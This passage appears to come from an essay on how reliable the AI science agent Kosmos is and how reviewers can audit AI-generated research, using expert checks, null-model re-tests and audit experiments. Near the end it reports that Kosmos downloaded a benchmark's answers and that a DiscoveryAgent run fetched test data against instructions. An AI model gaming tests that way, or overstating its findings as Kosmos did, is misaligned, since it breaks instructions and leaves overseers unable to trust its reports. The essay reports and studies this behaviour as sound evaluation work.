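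Under the scoring instructions, the expert's figures didn't have to match exactly as long as the analysis supported the central idea. The 85.5% is therefore not the share of printed numbers that were correct, and it isn't comparable with the 98.1% that ScientistOne's verifier matched to a log. Experts could also answer "unsure". If the statement was unclear, the researchers gave them clarification or more information, which ordinary readers of a Kosmos report don't get, and asked for a definite verdict.

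The sample is small, especially for interpretations. Even if the 19 statements were a simple random sample, the true accuracy could be from about 34% to 80%. Statements from the same report also tend to share data and mistakes, which increases the uncertainty.

Edison Scientific sells Kosmos, and its researchers chose the reports and ran the study. The company's *accelerating science at scale* advertises "80% reproducibility", which looks like the 79.4% rounded up. But nearly half the statements behind that figure were about literature or interpretation, and nobody reproduced an analysis to check them.

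The company has since rebuilt the system. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, call the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos" and describe a new agent that talks with the scientist during the work. They give no new accuracy figure.

### Conclusions that no notebook computes

Interpretations did worst in the expert checks, and they are also the hardest statements to support with links to notebooks. An interpretation usually combines several results, and no single notebook computes it. Links can take a reader to each result, but the reasoning that connects the results is only in the report's prose.

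In the mouse study, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as a membrane change that helps the brain adapt to cold. The expert pointed out that the control mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small difference might have no effect on the membranes. The conclusion could be unsound even if all three percentages were correct and bound to code.

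Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that the evaluators found many of its claims too strong.

The 57.9% may be too high, because experts were told to assume that the background results were correct. Data-analysis statements are right 85.5% of the time, so if an interpretation depends on one of them and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. If the interpretation depends on two such statements, the chance that all three are right falls to about 42%. These estimates are rough because errors in the same report are unlikely to be independent.

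### What following every link would take

An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code in 166 analysis sessions and reads 1,500 papers in another 36 sessions. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a person needs two hours to complete the notebook from one analysis session and 15 minutes to read a paper. That comes to 332 hours of analysis and 375 hours of reading, or about four months of full-time work. They present this as the time Kosmos saves, but it is also roughly the time a person would need to redo the whole run.

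Following only the links in the reports would take much less time. Each discovery contains about 25 claims that rest on eight or nine sessions, so a run with four discoveries has about 100 claims and up to 36 linked sessions. If a reviewer could read a session in half an hour, which is a guess, reading them all would take up to 18 hours. That is about three times as long as the political science journal spends checking a paper. Ifargan and colleagues checked every data-to-paper article by hand, but those were short papers with a single analysis.

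A reviewer who opened all 36 sessions would still have seen less than a fifth of the run. The other sessions might contain failed analyses, or dozens of correlations that Kosmos tried before it found one worth reporting, and a reviewer can't tell from a link to the successful analysis how many others there were.

### Three hypotheses tested against random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested Kosmos independently of the company. They took three hypotheses it had produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation and reconstructed the analyses from the same public datasets.

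To see whether the results were special, they used null models, which show what chance alone would produce. They measured how well Kosmos's chosen genes predicted an outcome, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes. If many random choices do as well, the original result is weak evidence. The second hypothesis named two genes, so there were four results:

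| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of genes controlled by the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Failed |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Failed |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | The same 16 | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Survived |
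| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index of 0.613 | 1.7% | Ambiguous |

Nusrat and Nusrat call the first hypothesis false, but four cell lines are too few to justify that. The correlation compares two rankings of the cell lines, and four items can be ranked in only 24 orders. Of these, 18 (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 8% of the time (2 of the 24 orders), above the usual 5% threshold. So the test could hardly have supported the hypothesis even if it was true. For the same reason, Kosmos had no good basis for presenting the link as a discovery.

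CDO1 did much better, but the test used the same data in which Kosmos had found it. About 39 out of 10,000 random genes had a correlation at least as strong. If Kosmos had searched thousands of genes and reported one of the best, this result would be unsurprising. The notebooks should show how many genes it tried, but Nusrat and Nusrat don't report a count. They acknowledge that an independent dataset would have been a better test.

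The twelve-gene result depends on the measure used. The concordance index is the share of patient pairs that a score puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Few random gene sets reached the twelve genes' 0.613. On a second measure, the hazard ratio, 37% of the random sets had an effect at least as large as theirs. That comparison is hard to interpret because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies between patients. The paper is inconsistent about this result. According to its results section, the twelve genes carry a "genuine signal", but according to its abstract, they do not capture a prognostic one.

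Kosmos's notebooks could also help explain the disagreement over OGT, where Kosmos reported a relationship and the reconstruction found almost none. Either Kosmos made an error or the two analyses grouped the genes differently. Nusrat and Nusrat provide their code only on request, so a reader can't easily compare the two analyses.

### Whether reviewers use the code

A brief search turned up no study that counts how often reviewers open or run linked code. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), an interview study of early-career researchers in human-computer interaction, those who had reviewed papers said they didn't ask authors for code or data, because the conferences didn't require it. That doesn't show whether they would use a link already provided in a paper. Many readers did run *Nature*'s 2014 demonstration notebook, but they may have done so only out of curiosity.

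In the Kosmos study, academic groups that rated the reports could open any linked session. The questionnaire asked how valuable and novel the findings were and how long they would have taken to produce, but not whether they contained errors. Somebody evidently read one session closely, in a study of heart scarring. Mitchener and colleagues cite that session and explain that one analysis failed partly because the data stored very small probabilities as zero. Kosmos had moved on to another method without fixing the failed analysis.

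The most direct evidence comes from the builders of a rival system. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) generated a paper from one of their system's runs, deliberately added errors, and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four people had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record of the run and an AI "audit agent" that could search it and answer questions.

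| | Paper and code | Also the run's records and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The abstract describes this as 14 times as many valid errors, but the first group had only one success, and a second would have halved the ratio. Some of the other 20 problems that this group reported may also have been real faults that nobody had planted. The second group had two advantages, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the first group didn't have. Still, one match among four people is a poor result for simply giving reviewers the code.

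The audit agent made mistakes too. It told one participant that the paper contained a numerical error but withdrew the claim when the participant pointed to a figure.

Queen and colleagues also tested how easily an AI auditor could use Kosmos's records. They took 50 claims from a Kosmos project on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked the auditor to find the altered ones. They repeated this with different selections of claims. One alteration raised the share of stars with a certain measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%, and the auditor caught it in only three of six audits. The dataset summary didn't contain the correct value and only pointed to a file that did. In another case, the correct value was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, and the auditor found the error in five of nine audits.

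The auditor did better with DiscoveryAgent's own records, which its builders had designed for this purpose. Without any records, the auditor's F1 score on the Kosmos claims fell to 0.135. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of planted errors found, and a perfect score is 1. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably raised very few warnings when it had nothing to check against.

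The records also showed that two systems had downloaded test data, which no planted error would have revealed. In a separate task on predicting the effects of protein mutations, Kosmos had downloaded the benchmark's answers from the internet, and Queen and colleagues excluded its result without giving it a second attempt. An early run of DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded test data, despite instructions not to. A participant's audit agent traced that download to a particular round, and the researchers restored the state before it and continued with stricter controls.

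Some researchers want reviewers to open the files behind a paper as part of their job. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that authors submit their code first, and that software then link each claim to the functions, settings and output files behind it before human reviewers see the paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI reviewers compared each of 117 AI-written papers with its experimental files, and two of the study's authors then inspected the paper, files and reviews together.
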